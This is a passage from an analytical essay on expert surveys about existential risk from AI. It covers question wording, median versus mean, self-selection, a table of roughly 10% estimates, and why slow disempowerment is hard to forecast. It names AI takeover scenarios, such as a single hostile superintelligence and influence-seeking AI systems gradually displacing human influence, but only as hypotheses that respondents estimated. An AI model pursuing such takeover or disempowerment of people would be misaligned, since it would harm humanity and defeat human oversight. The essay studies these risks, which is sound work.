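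The narrower question therefore got the higher median estimate. Every catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered each version, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. And when many people choose round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the result also fits what Sandberg and Bostrom call unpacking bias, the tendency to find an outcome more likely when someone describes how it might happen.

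Another question from the same survey shows a similar pattern. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category seems broader than the merged question, since a miserable but temporary tyranny might count. Yet only 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 41.2% to 51.4% for the merged versions, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The format may explain the gap, because respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes, and the example in brackets may have led some to think only of extinction. IFLScience also calls the 5% figure a mean, but it is a median, and the mean for the general question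 was 16.2%.

Changes in wording can have much larger effects. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), reports on the latest AI Impacts survey, which was conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they considered the automation of every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2098. If rewording can move a forecast by 56 years, readers should not give much weight to a difference between 5% and 10%.

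In this survey, the median for the general merged question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The results were published 21 months after respondents answered.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much various scenarios for the next thirty years worried them, which came closer to separating slow outcomes. Between 69% and 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian regimes controlling their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers do not imply that researchers expect a lasting dystopia more than an AI takeover, because a person can worry more about the likelier or nearer of two harms without thinking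 it permanent.

### A survey that separates them

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kind of catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. Clarke and colleagues (2021) published the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of five explanations:

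- a single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over the world;
- Christiano's "bang", caused by several influence-seeking AI systems;
- his "whimper", in which people "permanently lose some influence over the future";
- AI makes a war between humans far more destructive;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents therefore considered the slow loss of influence about as likely as the sudden superintelligence scenario, which had been studied much more. They were very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

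These percentages assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe, so they are not the overall probability of each scenario. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the whimper a 10% share of that chance, thinks the whimper has a 1% chance of occurring. The whimper option also excluded cases in which either of the two takeover scenarios happened. If people gradually lost influence and machines then seized power, the case would count only as a takeover. A dictator who slowly entrenched his rule with AI would presumably count as misuse.

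The results also show why medians can't simply be added or subtracted. The medians for the superintelligence, the bang and the whimper add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of respondents' totals for the three was 50%.

It is less clear what respondents thought they were dividing up. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong wrote that the definition included cases where humanity survives but, through "suboptimal use of AI", falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. This would cover a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented, the commenter noted. Clarke and his colleagues had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. By the same logic, a permanent stagnation that AI could have ended would count as a catastrophe due to AI, and nobody knows how many respondents allowed for that.

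Estimates for slow outcomes also depend on what might happen first. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that some may have done so because they now expected other disasters to happen sooner. Slow processes are especially exposed to this effect. Suppose value erosion has a 20% chance of ruining the future if given enough time, but there is a 30% chance that a sudden disaster ends everything first. The probability of ruin by erosion is then 14%. If better safety work cut the chance of sudden disaster to 10%, the probability of ruin by erosion would rise to 18%, even though nothing about erosion had changed.

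### Who answered

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are unusually optimistic about AI's capabilities. Questions about catastrophe can instead attract people who are unusually worried. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with differences in wording and format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

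AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by leaving risk out of its invitations and paying people to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in a FAQ on the method that in 2023 the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject and may never have asked what permanent disempowerment would involve.

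Survey results can leave out people who refuse to give an estimate. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which one question covered both extinction before 2050 and a comparable permanent loss of control. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low. A third group said that too little was known for any estimate, so an average would leave them out.

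*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The agreement between these answers and the latest human median is weak confirmation of that median, because the models learned from human writing, which probably included earlier surveys and discussion of them.

### One number for different questions

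Several other estimates are also about 10%. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. NDTV also describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of a much smaller disaster. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

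| Who gave about 10% | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | AI kills at least a million people | Before 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A hundred years |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit |
| MIT panel | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without further safeguards | Five years |
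| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Potentially a decade |
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | Extinction | A decade |

Hinton and Hubinger are far more pessimistic than the Oxford participants, who gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction before 2100. Only Ord's figure and the AI Impacts median include futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential or power.

### Why slow outcomes are hard to forecast

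Forecasters learn how accurate they are by answering questions that somebody can later settle. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels, asks for specific predictions and measures their accuracy over time. According to a Bloomberg article summarised by the Greek news site Insider.gr, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Anyone could check afterwards whether this had happened. But if people gradually and permanently lost all influence over society without a rise in deaths, the correct answer to the institute's question would be no.

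Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for the opposite choice, asking a question that specifies no mechanism, capability or date. The criticism is fair, since no future event short of catastrophe could prove an answer too high. A date would make the question easier to settle but would exclude catastrophes that take longer. Grace points out that a 5% risk within a hundred years implies at least a 5% risk for all time. This is true, but it doesn't show how much to add for later centuries, when a process like evolutionary erosion might do most of its damage.

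Forecasts of extinction are hard to score because nobody would be left to do it. Plenty of people could check a forecast of a slow catastrophe after it began, but they could not observe that the loss was permanent. Suppose that a brutal regime takes over the world in 2050, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the regime will never fall or that it has a 1% chance of falling each year. If the regime is still in power in 2100, the forecaster should raise the probability that it is permanent to only 62%. After 200 years in power, the probability would be 88%. If the alternative were a 0.1% chance of falling each year, fifty years in power would raise the probability from 50% to just 51%.

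Forecasters could instead predict something observable that makes a permanent loss more likely. One candidate, based on Caplan's estimates, is the number of independent countries. A forecast of whether only one will be left in 2100 could be scored. But the 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism that Caplan attaches to a single world state would still be his own judgment, and finding out whether such a regime had lasted as long as he feared would take at least another thousand years.
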